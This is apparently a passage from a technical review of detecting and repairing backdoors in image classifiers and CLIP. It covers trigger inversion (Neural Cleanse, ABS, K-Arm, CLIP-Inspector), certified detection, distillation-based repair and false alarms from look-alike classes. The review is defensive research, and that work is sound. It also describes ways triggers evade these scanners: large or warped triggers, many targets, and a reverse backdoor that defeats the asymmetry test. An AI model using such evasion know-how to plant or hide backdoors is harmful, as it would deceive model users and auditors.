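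These bounds enclose the distance between the samples, which can be far from the distance between the classes. For 1,000 images of each one-pixel class, the sliced distance is about 0.02 and the lifted distance is just under 23. The best Euclidean matching of the samples gives a distance of about 22, which is within the bounds, but the true distance between the classes is 1.

A small sliced distance also doesn't guarantee that two classes are close. Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, describe the best possible guarantees for distributions confined to a ball in d dimensions. The full distance is at most a constant times the sliced distance to the power 1/d, or a constant times the max-sliced distance to the power 2/(d + 2). In 3,072 dimensions, reducing the sliced distance from one to one millionth lowers the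 first bound by less than half a percent. These bounds are for the worst case, and they also prove much tighter ones for some distributions concentrated on a limited number of points.

### Average distance and smallest distance

Even a perfectly measured transport cost is an average, so it can be large when some pairs are close. If 99% of cats had to move 300 to become dogs and the other 1% had to move only 1, the average would still be about 297.

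Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest distance instead. They call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. In principle, a model can then label every input correctly and keep that label under any change smaller than r, because the changed input is still nearer to its own class than to any other. For each training and test image in four image sets, they found the nearest training image with a different label. Their ground cost was the largest change in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

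| Image set | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual size of adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The CIFAR-10 figure means that any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness levels out of 255 in at least one value. It barely constrains the sum of absolute changes. For the closest pair, whose largest change is exactly 0.212, that sum could be anywhere from 0.212 to 651, and for other pairs it could be higher. Turning a single pixel from black to white makes a largest change of 1, which exceeds the gap of 0.212, while a blend over the whole image at an opacity of 0.1 changes each value by at most 0.1.

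The minimum distance between two classes depends only on the closest pair of examples, so one bad label can distort it. The SVHN training set contained the same image twice with different labels, which makes the minimum zero. Yang and colleagues got a minimum of 0.094 after removing three of the 73,257 images. Classes can overlap far more in other kinds of data. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), five of 13 datasets had nearly identical examples with different labels, and separating the classes required removing between 3% and 32% of the examples. Most of these five datasets had features reduced to two values.

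Sampling also inflates the minimum, because the closest possible pair may not be in the data. In the one-pixel example, a source image and a target image can be as little as 1 apart in summed changes, but the closest of the million pairs in two samples of 1,000 images would be about 960 apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures describe the datasets rather than the underlying distributions. They suggest that photographs of dogs that look like cats may exist but are too rare to appear in standard image sets.

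To judge an individual flip, an examiner needs a third quantity. Let D(x) be the distance from the input x to the nearest input that people would assign to the target class. If the shift is smaller than D(x), the correct label cannot have become the target class. The three quantities have a fixed order:

smallest separation ≤ average of D(x) ≤ W(P, Q).

The second inequality holds because any coupling pairs x with members of the target class, and every member is at least D(x) away. In the earlier example on a line, the source class was 0 and 2 and the target class was 5 and 7. D(0) is 5 and D(2) is 3, so the smallest separation is 3 and the average of D(x) is 4. The transport cost is 5. A shift of 3 is below the transport cost, but it turns 2 into 5, a genuine member of the target class.

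A claim about a single flip therefore requires D(x), measured in the same ground cost as the shift, while a claim about every possible flip requires the smallest separation. The transport cost W(P, Q) cannot support either claim, because it can be far larger than both of these distances. A dataset cannot provide a lower bound on D(x), because the nearest target image in it may be much farther from x than the nearest possible one.

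## Detectors and repairs that look for small shifts

An examiner usually has a finished model and at most a few thousand clean images, too few for a good estimate of the transport cost between classes, W(P, Q). Each practical defense therefore uses a substitute that is easier to compute, and a shift counts as small only relative to that substitute.

Many detectors start by searching for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign many inputs to a given class. Researchers call this trigger inversion because the search works backward from an output to a pattern that could cause it.

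### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, developed the version that many later detectors adapt. They consider an attacker whose trigger sends images of every other class to one target class t. Let δ_t be the size of the smallest pattern that does this. The planted trigger is one such pattern, so δ_t cannot exceed the trigger's size |T|. Wang and colleagues expect every other class to need a far larger pattern:

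δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i, for every class i other than t.

The left half follows from the definitions if the trigger works on every image, but the right half is an assumption, the counterpart of Proposition 4.1. δ_i measures how far images must move before this model outputs class i, and that distance can be much smaller than the distance to real members of class i.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take one class t as the suspected target. Give every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1 and a replacement color. Stamping the pattern on an image x produces (1 − m) · x + m · p, where m is the mask and p holds the colors.
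2. Adjust m and p to minimize ℓ(t, f(stamped x)) + λ|m| over the clean images. The loss ℓ is high when the model's output is far from t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The program keeps changing the weight λ so that the pattern flips more than 99% of the images while the mask stays as small as possible.
3. Repeat this for every class, to get one mask size per class.
4. Find the median of the sizes and how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation. Multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation.
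5. Divide each class's distance from the median by this number to get its anomaly index. Flag the class if the index is above 2 and the mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 74 and 78. The median is 67, and the median absolute deviation is 4.5, or 6.7 after scaling. The class with size 12 has an anomaly index of 55/6.7, or 8.2, so the examiner flags it. If its size were 50 instead, the index would be about 2.5, still above the limit, although 50 is three quarters of the median. If the ten sizes were 12, 25, 30, 45, 60, 70, 80, 95, 110 and 130, the median would be nearly the same, at 65, but the class with size 12 would have an index of only 1.1, and the examiner would not flag it.

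The test therefore looks for a shift whose size is unusual within one model. It doesn't check whether that shift is far smaller than the others, which the inequality requires, or compare its size with the distance between real classes.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models that recognize digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had a class with an anomaly index above 3, while no class in the clean versions of these models reached 2. The recovered patterns were smaller than the attackers' triggers, in one case by a factor of about 11.

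| Model | Mask size of the planted trigger | Mask size of the recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the last two models, the recovered pattern also looked different from the planted one and sat in another part of the image. A fairly large trigger can leave behind a much smaller shortcut, which helps detection. But an examiner who recovers a small pattern has not necessarily found anything an attacker designed.

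Detection fails when the trigger is too large. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, white squares wider than 14 pixels needed masks about as large as those of the clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for a face model with 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues explain that the limit depends on how large a change is needed to push images into the uninfected classes. A trigger of a given size can therefore be detectable in one model but not in another.

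### Too many classes, or too few

The more classes a model has, the more clean ones are likely to be flagged by chance. If the sizes for clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall more than two standard deviations below the median, or 29 classes out of 1,283. In their backdoored YouTube Face model, Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 23 classes besides the real target. They call this unproblematic because those classes are more vulnerable than the rest and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. These false flags may be acceptable when the aim is to repair a model, but not when a flag is used to accuse someone of tampering.

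An attacker can also plant several backdoors with different targets. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, the outlier test had trouble finding them because small masks were no longer unusual, even though every infected class still had a smaller mask than every clean one.

The test cannot work with only two classes, because both sizes are equally far from their median. Both therefore have an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, no matter how different they are. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) therefore replaced the size comparison with a measure called expected transferability. They look for the smallest change that flips each image, calculate the share of other images in the same class that it also flips, and average these shares.

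Take two random images of the class. Let M be the probability that each image's change also flips the other image, and N the probability that neither does. The remaining probability, 1 − M − N, divides equally between the two one-way cases, so

expected transferability = M + (1 − M − N)/2 = 1/2 + (M − N)/2.

The result is above 1/2 exactly when mutual success is more likely than mutual failure. A planted trigger makes mutual success likely, because the same pattern works on both images. In the clean models that people have tested, mutual failure is usually more likely, so the threshold can be fixed at 1/2 for any number of classes. But a clean model would also score above 1/2 if most images of a class shared an accidental weakness.

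### Class distances that training can enlarge

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Orthogonalization*, use trigger inversion to define a distance between two classes. The distance from class a to class b is the average size of the smallest change that makes the model label images of a as b:

‖a → b‖ = min E‖T(x) − x‖, over all transformations T that flip a to b.

In practice they take 100 images of class a and run Neural Cleanse's search until one pattern flips 90% of them. They do this three times and keep the smallest result.

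The class distance of Tao and colleagues depends on the model and usually differs between a → b and b → a, whereas the class separation W(P, Q) depends only on the images and is the same in both directions. In a clean model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it took a pattern of size 615 to make the model classify turtles as birds but 1,058 to make it classify dogs as cats, even though dogs and cats look much more alike to a person than turtles and birds do.

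The distance is a property of the model, so more training can change it. Tao and colleagues pick a pair of classes and search, in each direction, for the smallest pattern that makes the model mistake one class for the other. They stamp both patterns on training images and train the model to keep the true labels, then repeat this with new patterns and other pairs. They harden both directions together because hardening one at a time pushed the boundary back and forth. A scheduler gives most of the training to pairs whose distance is still growing.

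| Clean model | Average class distance before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 53.5 | 109.7 | 91.52% | 90.34% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 60.7 | 121.6 | 88.09% | 86.81% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 61.1 | 92.9 | 92.30% | 91.48% |
| House numbers, ResNet32 | 55.1 | 160.7 | 95.15% | 94.49% |

The photographs of cats and dogs and the transport cost between them stayed the same throughout, but the value in the first row doubled. A small class distance of this kind can therefore result from how the model was trained, even when the classes are far apart and nobody planted a backdoor.

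Tao and colleagues also tested whether larger distances reduce false alarms. The best-performing detector in one round of the TrojAI competition had reported 32 clean models as backdoored. Tao and colleagues hardened just these 32 models, which they knew to be clean. The detector then reported only 6 of them, and it still found all the backdoored models it had found before. But an examiner doesn't know which models are clean, and hardening a backdoored model destroys the evidence of its backdoor. On 59 backdoored TrojAI models, the same training cut the average attack success rate from almost 100% to 1%.

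Their own proposal avoids this difficulty. Developers would harden a model before release and publish its class distances. If someone later planted a small trigger, the distance to the target class would drop below the published figure. Comparing the model with its own earlier record would give an examiner much stronger evidence than comparing its classes with each other. However, the proposal requires a trusted developer and does not help with a model that was backdoored from the start.

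Hardening can also increase the distance between two classes only so far. In one of the six models that remained false alarms, two road signs differed by a single arrow. Hardening raised the distance between them from 1,842 to 3,964, still less than the 4,215 that Tao and colleagues give for a planted trigger.

### A guarantee for small and robust triggers

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, ask when a detector is certain to catch a backdoor. Instead of searching for a trigger, their certified backdoor detector adds random noise to clean images and checks whether the classifier predicts one class suspiciously often.

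The examiner takes one correctly classified image from each of the K classes, makes 1,024 copies of each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and records how often the model outputs every class. Averaging these frequencies over the K images gives one number per class, and the largest is the local dominant probability. With four classes and mild noise, a clean model should mostly assign the noisy copies to their original image's class, so every average is about 0.25. If a backdoor's region of the input space lies close to the other three images and 40% of their noisy copies fall inside it, the target class's average rises to (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

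Xiang and colleagues raise σ until the noisy copies rarely keep their original labels. At that point, one class can dominate even in a model without a backdoor. Twenty clean ten-class models for house numbers had an average local dominant probability of 0.445, far above the ideal 0.1.

To learn which values are normal, Xiang and colleagues train up to 100 clean models, called shadow models, on a small set of trusted images and compute the statistic for each. With 100 shadow models, the strictest setting flags the suspect model if its value is higher than at least 95 of theirs. Shadow models trained on so little data sometimes have extreme values, so a looser setting discards the 20 highest as outliers and flags the suspect if its value is higher than at least 76 of the remaining 80.

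Whether detection is guaranteed depends on the trigger's size and robustness. Let Δ be the largest Euclidean distance by which the trigger moves any of the K images. Let π be its robustness, the lowest probability, over those images, that a triggered image still gets the target class after the noise. Let s be the value that the suspect model's statistic has to exceed. The model is certain to raise an alarm if

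Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof starts with a triggered image for which the model assigns the target class to at least a share π of the noisy copies. Removing the trigger moves the center of the noise by at most Δ, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the share stays at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ). If this bound is more than s for every image, the average share is also more than s.

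Suppose σ is 1.14, the value used for CIFAR-10, and s is 0.5. Detection is guaranteed for a trigger with a robustness of 0.95 up to a size of 1.88, but for one with a robustness of 0.6 only up to 0.29. The patch that Tang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 has a length of 2.37, which exceeds both limits, assuming the same pixel scale.

The experiments show the same dependence on size. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered 98% of attacks that used random triggers no longer than 0.75, and the detector caught 98%. For ordinary square patches on the same dataset, the guarantee covered at most 25%, though the detector caught 75%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low coverage of patches to their larger size. Warping attacks bend each image so slightly that people can hardly see the change, but they fell outside the guarantee and evaded the detector because noise easily disrupts them.

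The results above concern whether a backdoor raises an alarm. Xiang and colleagues have only a bound on the false alarm rate to support the reverse inference, that an alarm indicates a backdoor. The bound assumes that clean models under inspection tend to have lower values of the detector's statistic than the shadow models. For the looser setting, it approaches 24% as the number of shadow models grows. In the comparison with other detectors, their detector flagged none of the clean models for traffic signs or house numbers, but 25% of those for CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues also tested whether an excess of training images from one class raises the statistic without a backdoor, and found that it didn't.

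### Repair by smoothing

DHBE, the repair method of Yan and colleagues, starts from a model that somebody has already diagnosed as backdoored. It trains a second network, the student, to copy the first one, the teacher, in everything except strong responses to small patches. This kind of copying is known as distillation. The student starts with the teacher's weights, and because the defender has no training data, two further networks supply the inputs:

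- A sample generator makes artificial images on which the student and the teacher disagree as much as possible.
- A trigger generator makes patches that change the student's output as much as possible.

The student then learns to minimize

|T(x) − S(x)| + λ|S(x) − S(x + p)|.

T(x) and S(x) are the outputs of teacher and student on an artificial image x, before conversion to probabilities, and p is a generated patch at a random position. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher. The second, the smoothness term, has weight λ = 0.1 and penalizes any change in the student's output when the patch appears. After every three updates of the student, each generator gets one update, to find new disagreements and more damaging patches. The whole process takes about six hours on one graphics card.

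The patches are 5 by 5 pixels with three color values per pixel, and no value can change by more than 1, so the summed change is at most 75. By Yan and colleagues' estimates, this is 27% of the distance between cats and dogs. The algorithm doesn't use that distance, and the defender sets the budget without measuring any class differences. The inequality between transport costs is a reason to expect that a budget of 75 spares real class differences.

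Yan and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, combining three ways of planting a backdoor with square triggers 2, 3 and 5 pixels wide. The table gives the means over all nine. It includes two rival repairs that were given the target class. One is based on Neural Cleanse, and the other, generative distribution modeling, searches for a family of working triggers instead of one.

| Repair | Clean images used | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
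|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.95% | 87.31% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2,000 | 90.57% | 14.31% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 93.43% | 19.66% |
| Generative distribution modeling | 1,000 | 94.19% | 0.27% |
| DHBE | none | 94.27% | 1.59% |

DHBE removed nearly all of the backdoor behavior while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point, without data and without knowing the target. When Yan and colleagues stamped the same trigger on each image nine times, the average attack success rate was 1.20% after DHBE, compared with 60.50% after fine-tuning, so the student model had lost most of its response to the trigger.

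It is less clear how much of this is due to the smoothness term. With λ set to zero, the attack success rate for one 3-by-3 trigger still fell from 100% to 8.9%. Yan and colleagues explain that the patched images still passed through the student during training and affected its internal averages. Plain distillation, which used no patched images, left an average success rate of 50% over many triggers and up to 98% for some. Exposure to patched images therefore seems to account for much of the drop, and the smoothness term removes most of what remains.

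The experiments also cover less than the theory. Yan and colleagues define smoothness for every change whose sum stays below a limit, and their table of transport costs includes waves, watermarks and hidden bits. But all nine attacks used square patches, and the trigger generator produces only patches. Two-bit steganography changes a CIFAR-10 image by at most 36 in total, well within the limit of 75, but it spreads that change over the whole image, so the experiments don't test whether DHBE removes such triggers.

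A successful repair also does not show that the transport criterion can diagnose a backdoor. Yan and colleagues knew that all nine models were backdoored, and the same training would also weaken a clean model's accidental responses to patches.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

A search can only recover a trigger of the kind it looks for. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that earlier inversion methods limit only the trigger's size in pixels and miss triggers that change the style of an image. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) lists triggers made of several parts as another difficult case. It also reports near-perfect accuracy for DeBackdoor, a trigger search for examiners with little data.

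The same limit applies to object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. Reese and colleagues describe ODSCAN, an inversion method from the TrojAI program that can scan such a model in a few hundred seconds with high accuracy. It searches for polygon-shaped patches, since most backdoors in object detectors use patches. To separate triggers from adversarial patches, it considers both the success rate and the model's confidence in each labeled box, so it doesn't rely on size alone.

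Some of the newest detectors do not use inversion. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents DFBScanner, which inspects the weights of a model's last layer. On a benchmark with over 5,000 backdoored models, it caught 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking a millisecond per model. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) checks whether an object detector predicts some classes more often on clean images than their frequency in the training data would suggest. For triggers that affect every object in a scene, its accuracy was 27.32 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. These results show that backdoors leave other traces in a model, but they are not evidence for the transport criterion, because neither method measures an input shift.

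*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, still searches for triggers. It is designed for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with written class names. Customers often pay a provider to adapt CLIP to their own classes. In the method the paper studies, the provider trains only a small extra network that adjusts the text for each picture, and a dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that network.

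Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that reaches a fixed success rate, while CLIP-Inspector fixes the size limit and searches for the most successful pattern. For each candidate class, CLIP-Inspector looks for a single pattern that changes no pixel value by more than 4 levels out of 255. The search uses 1,000 unlabeled pictures, which need not belong to any of the classes, and maximizes the gap between the model's score for the candidate class and its highest score for any other class. The examiner then combines the pattern's success rate on other pictures with how low the loss fell during the search, and flags the model if one class stands out by more than two standard deviations.

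A small shift here means one that changes each value only slightly. The total change can still be large. The version of CLIP in these tests takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so changing every value by 4 levels out of 255 adds up to 2,361 when values are scaled from 0 to 1, slightly more than an opaque patch of 28 by 28 pixels could change. A penalty on the total size works badly for such triggers because, according to Jindal and colleagues, it drives the search toward a few pixels with extreme values instead of a faint pattern over the whole picture.

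The test set had 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten image datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly. Its AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one, was 0.973. Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, no better than guessing, and Pixel Backdoor, a newer inversion method, scored 0.687. The AUROC is more informative than the 47 out of 50, because a detector that flagged every model would have been right 40 times. CLIP-Inspector raised one false alarm, but with only ten clean models, its false-alarm rate remains uncertain.

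A further experiment suggests that the recovered patterns are related to the planted triggers. Jindal and colleagues retrained the backdoored models on correctly labeled pictures containing the recovered pattern, and the real trigger's success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%. It fell only to 47.0% when they used a pattern recovered for the wrong class, and to 52.7% when they used a random pattern. This result is better evidence than a pattern's small size that the search found the backdoor and not some other weakness, but an examiner can't run the check because it requires the real trigger.

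Jindal and colleagues also tested CLIP-Inspector against an attacker who trains the model to ignore near copies of the trigger. It still found 8 of these 10 backdoors, and the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 64%. The researchers have not tested semantic triggers, which are meaningful properties of the picture.

The three errors in the main test were a false alarm on a clean model for aircraft types and missed backdoors in a texture model and a satellite-image model. Jindal and colleagues attribute all three to classes that the model can barely tell apart. When classes are that close, a small change may move a picture from one to another even without a backdoor, so a planted shortcut no longer stands out.

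## Small differences that rightly change the label

The training set for the second round of the TrojAI competition contained 552 clean models and 552 backdoored ones. Each model classified pictures of made-up traffic signs into 5 to 25 classes. A sign was a colored shape with a symbol in the middle, pasted onto a street photograph. In clean model 123, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, both flagged this model as backdoored.

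ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, raises the activity of individual units in a network to find those that push many inputs toward one class. It then searches for a small patch with the same effect. In model 123, it found a patch that made the model classify one octagon as another. The patch looked like the second octagon's symbol, so the search had found the difference between the two classes.

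If a patch covers the old symbol on a sign with a new one, a person would give the sign the new label too, so the model is right to change its output. Any model that tells these two classes apart has to react strongly to a small region of the picture. However, Liu and colleagues report no human labels for the patched signs, and a patch beside the old symbol would leave the sign with no clear label.

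### The distance between two octagons

The competition's organizers chose the street backgrounds at random, so we can pair each picture of the first octagon with an identical picture that has the second symbol. If the symbols fit within k pixels, with three color values each, no pair differs by more than 3k in summed changes, so the class separation W(P, Q) is at most 3k. A patch of k pixels also changes the input by at most 3k, so a trigger as large as the symbol is not "far smaller" than the class separation, and Proposition 4.1 fails for this pair. The transport criterion, applied with the true distances, would not classify the flip as planted.

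The scanners raised an alarm because they don't use this distance. Neural Cleanse compares the size of a patch with the sizes of the patches it finds for other classes, and ABS uses a fixed pixel limit. An octagon needs a much bigger change to become a triangle than to become another octagon, so the patch that turns one octagon into another looks suspiciously small.

An examiner would do better to look at the signs than to measure the class separation from data, which would probably not have helped. Competitors received 10 to 20 clean images per class, each with a different street behind the sign. The best matching between two such sets would mostly measure differences between streets, as with the one-pixel classes, so the octagons would seem far apart.

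Looking at the patch is less reliable. In another clean model, two signs, including their symbols, were so alike that Liu and colleagues think a small, arbitrary change may be enough to flip the output. The patch that ABS found does not have to resemble either symbol. The team's filter for false alarms, which checks whether a patch consists of features that separate the two classes, did not rule out the false alarm for this model.

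### A junco's beak in the corner

Liu and colleagues also tested a clean, publicly available model trained on ImageNet. A 25-by-25-pixel patch in the top left corner made it label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, a kind of sparrow. The patch shows something like a junco's eyes and beak, and would cover 1.2% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, a common size for such models.

This counterexample is less clean than the octagons because the correct label stays the same. A hummingbird with a junco's beak pasted into the corner of the picture is still a hummingbird, so the model's new output is wrong. The similarity of the two birds helps explain the mistake.

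Liu and colleagues call both cases natural backdoors and argue that they are inevitable, so nobody should blame the models or their makers. The argument holds for the octagons, because even a perfect model must react to the symbol. It is less convincing for the birds, because a better model could take into account that the beak is unattached and that the rest of the picture shows a hummingbird.

### How many clean models the scanners flagged

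The number of false alarms depends on how large a patch the scanner is allowed to use. The planted polygon triggers in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner has to search patches of up to 3,200 pixels to find them all. At that limit, ABS may flag over 400 of the 552 clean models. Even if it also caught all 276 models with polygon triggers, at most 276 of 676 alarms, or 41%, would be correct, compared with 33% if it flagged all 828 models.

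In a public repository where 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, the same rates would produce 10 correct alarms and about 717 false ones.

Lower limits cause fewer false alarms but miss some planted triggers. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for polygon triggers.

| Scanner and round | Patch limit in pixels | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
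|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2 | 900 | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 54% |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | – | 180 of 252 | 332 of 552 | 35% |
| ABS, round 3 | 1,600 | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 53% |
| ABS, round 4 | 1,200 | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 28% |

Look-alike classes cause only some of these false alarms, and we can't tell how many from the counts. In round 4, competitors had 2 to 5 clean images per class, so a search could easily find a patch that happened to work on all of them. Clean models also have weaknesses between classes that look nothing alike.

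The organizers noticed the problem after round 2. For round 3 they tried to push the classes further apart with adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered images with their original labels. At equal patch limits, ABS then flagged a smaller share of the clean models, though still many at the higher limits. But this training doesn't change the signs themselves, and some octagons still differ only by a symbol.

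### Comparing the two directions

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found another pair of look-alike classes in clean model 262 of round 4, which Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported as backdoored. A small patch resembling the symbol of class 20 made the model classify class 4 images as class 20, and a patch of similar size caused the reverse error. In backdoored model 556, a small patch turned class 13 into class 1, but the reverse change was much harder.

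This difference makes sense because transport cost is symmetric. If two classes are close, a small change can turn either into the other. But an attacker who wants stop signs to be classified as speed limit signs doesn't need the reverse.

Shen and colleagues built this comparison into their scanner, K-Arm. Late in the search, its score for a pair of classes is roughly

size of the patch from target to source / size of the patch from source to target.

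Two patches with sizes of 220 and 200 give a score of 1.1, which suggests look-alike classes, while sizes of 1,500 and 100 give a score of 15, which suggests a backdoor. Adding the comparison raised the scanner's accuracy from 75% to 89% in round 2, 79% to 91% in round 3, and 80% to 89% in round 4.

This test still relies on size, but it doesn't require an estimate of the class separation. It can miss a backdoor if the attacker plants a second one that leads from the target class back to the source class, because the pair then looks like two similar classes. It can also wrongly flag a clean model. When Tao and colleagues used trigger inversion to measure class distances in clean models, the distance from one class to another usually differed from the distance back.

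### A test on faces

Yan and colleagues had doubts about face recognition, where each class is an individual person, so they tested DHBE on VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs that vary in pose and age. They picked 100 people at random, trained models on 64 by 64 pixel images and planted a square trigger.

| Trigger | Accuracy before repair | After | Attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
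| 3 by 3 pixels | 96.85% | 96.32% | 99.97% | 6.49% |
| 5 by 5 pixels | 96.75% | 95.84% | 99.97% | 0.01% |

The repair worked and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The other repair, based on Neural Cleanse, left the larger trigger with a 97.05% success rate.

But the experiment is weak evidence that the method is safe for fine-grained classes, because its classes may not have been close together. Yan and colleagues list class distances for digits and CIFAR photographs but not for faces. A hundred people chosen at random are unlikely to include many look-alikes. Their photographs also differ in pose and lighting, which may keep pixel distances large even between similar faces.

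The results on other image sets also suggest that the faces were an easy case. With the same settings, DHBE lowered accuracy by only 0.53 and 0.91 points on faces, compared with 1.24 and 2.12 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.00 and 4.22 points on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Accuracy should have fallen most on the faces if they had been unusually close together. Before DHBE was applied, the backdoored models were also about 97% accurate on faces, compared with 77% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on Mini-ImageNet.

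Accuracy averaged over 100 people can also hide a serious error. Suppose the repaired model labeled every picture of one person as that person's twin. If everyone had the same number of test pictures, overall accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point. A more demanding test would choose the most similar pairs of people and count how often the model confuses the two people in each pair.

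### Changes that a model should not ignore

DHBE trains a model to react less to small patches, but a model that tells the two octagons apart has to react to the symbol. Liu and colleagues found a hint that such training can do harm when they retrained ten CIFAR-10 models to ignore the patterns a scanner had found. The five backdoored models lost 1.0 point of accuracy on average, and the smallest pattern that still worked grew from 19 to 97 pixels. The five clean models lost 2.8 points, and their smallest working pattern grew only from 25.8 to 60.2 pixels.

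Tramèr and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which a model ignores a change that it should notice. They call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. It is an edited input x* that meets three conditions:

- the edit is small, so |x* − x| ≤ ε for some limit ε;
- people give x* a different label from x, and still recognize it as one of the classes;
- the model gives both the same label.

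An ordinary adversarial example makes a model react when it should not. Here the model fails to react when it should.

Tramèr and colleagues produced such edits for handwritten digits by taking a digit and finding the nearest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They limited the size of the edits in two ways. One version changed as few pixels as possible, by any amount, and copied only part of the difference between the two images. The other could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

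| Limit on the edit | Label changed, edits by program | Label changed, edits by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, any amount | 55% | – |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits got a new label. The successful few-pixel edits changed 25.9 pixels on average, about the area of a 5-by-5 patch. In the digit model that Wang and colleagues used to test Neural Cleanse, the planted trigger had a mask size of 16. A real change from one digit to another can therefore be only about 1.6 times the size of a planted trigger.

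Each of these edits was made for a single image of a digit, whereas a trigger is usually one pattern that works on most of a class. The study shows that an image can be a small distance from an image of another class, but not that any single pattern turns most 3s into 5s. For the octagons, one pattern might be enough, because the symbol is always in the middle of the sign.

Models trained to withstand small changes did worse on these edits than an ordinary network. When the edit changed few pixels and people saw a new digit, the ordinary network agreed with them 80% of the time, while five models trained for robustness agreed 27% to 58% of the time. Jacobsen (2019) had reported the same pattern in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

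Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On digits edited by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when the edits had turned one digit into another.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this damage, because the MNIST digits are centered and cleaned up and include nothing like the edited digits. A model can do well on them with crude features that survive large changes, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps predict an 8 in this collection. Likewise, DHBE's high accuracy on faces does not prove that the repaired model kept every fine distinction. But DHBE is less likely to do such damage, because it suppresses reactions only to 5-by-5 patches, while the robust models resist changes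 anywhere in the image.

### Photographs that people relabel

Small changes can probably make the original label wrong for photographs as well as digits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, altered CIFAR-10 pictures to fool their most robust model, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. From a small study with human raters, they estimate that about 10% of the altered pictures no longer fit their original label. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the summed change to a picture was at most 96, which is between the maximum for an opaque 5-by-5 patch (75) and that for a 6-by-6 patch (108).

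In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used larger photographs of animals in nine groups, such as dogs, birds and fish. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose a group. The team used a robust network to compute an alteration for each picture, with a Euclidean length of at most 30, well below the typical distance between two photographs. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture, an alteration of length 30 changes each value by about 20 brightness levels out of 255.

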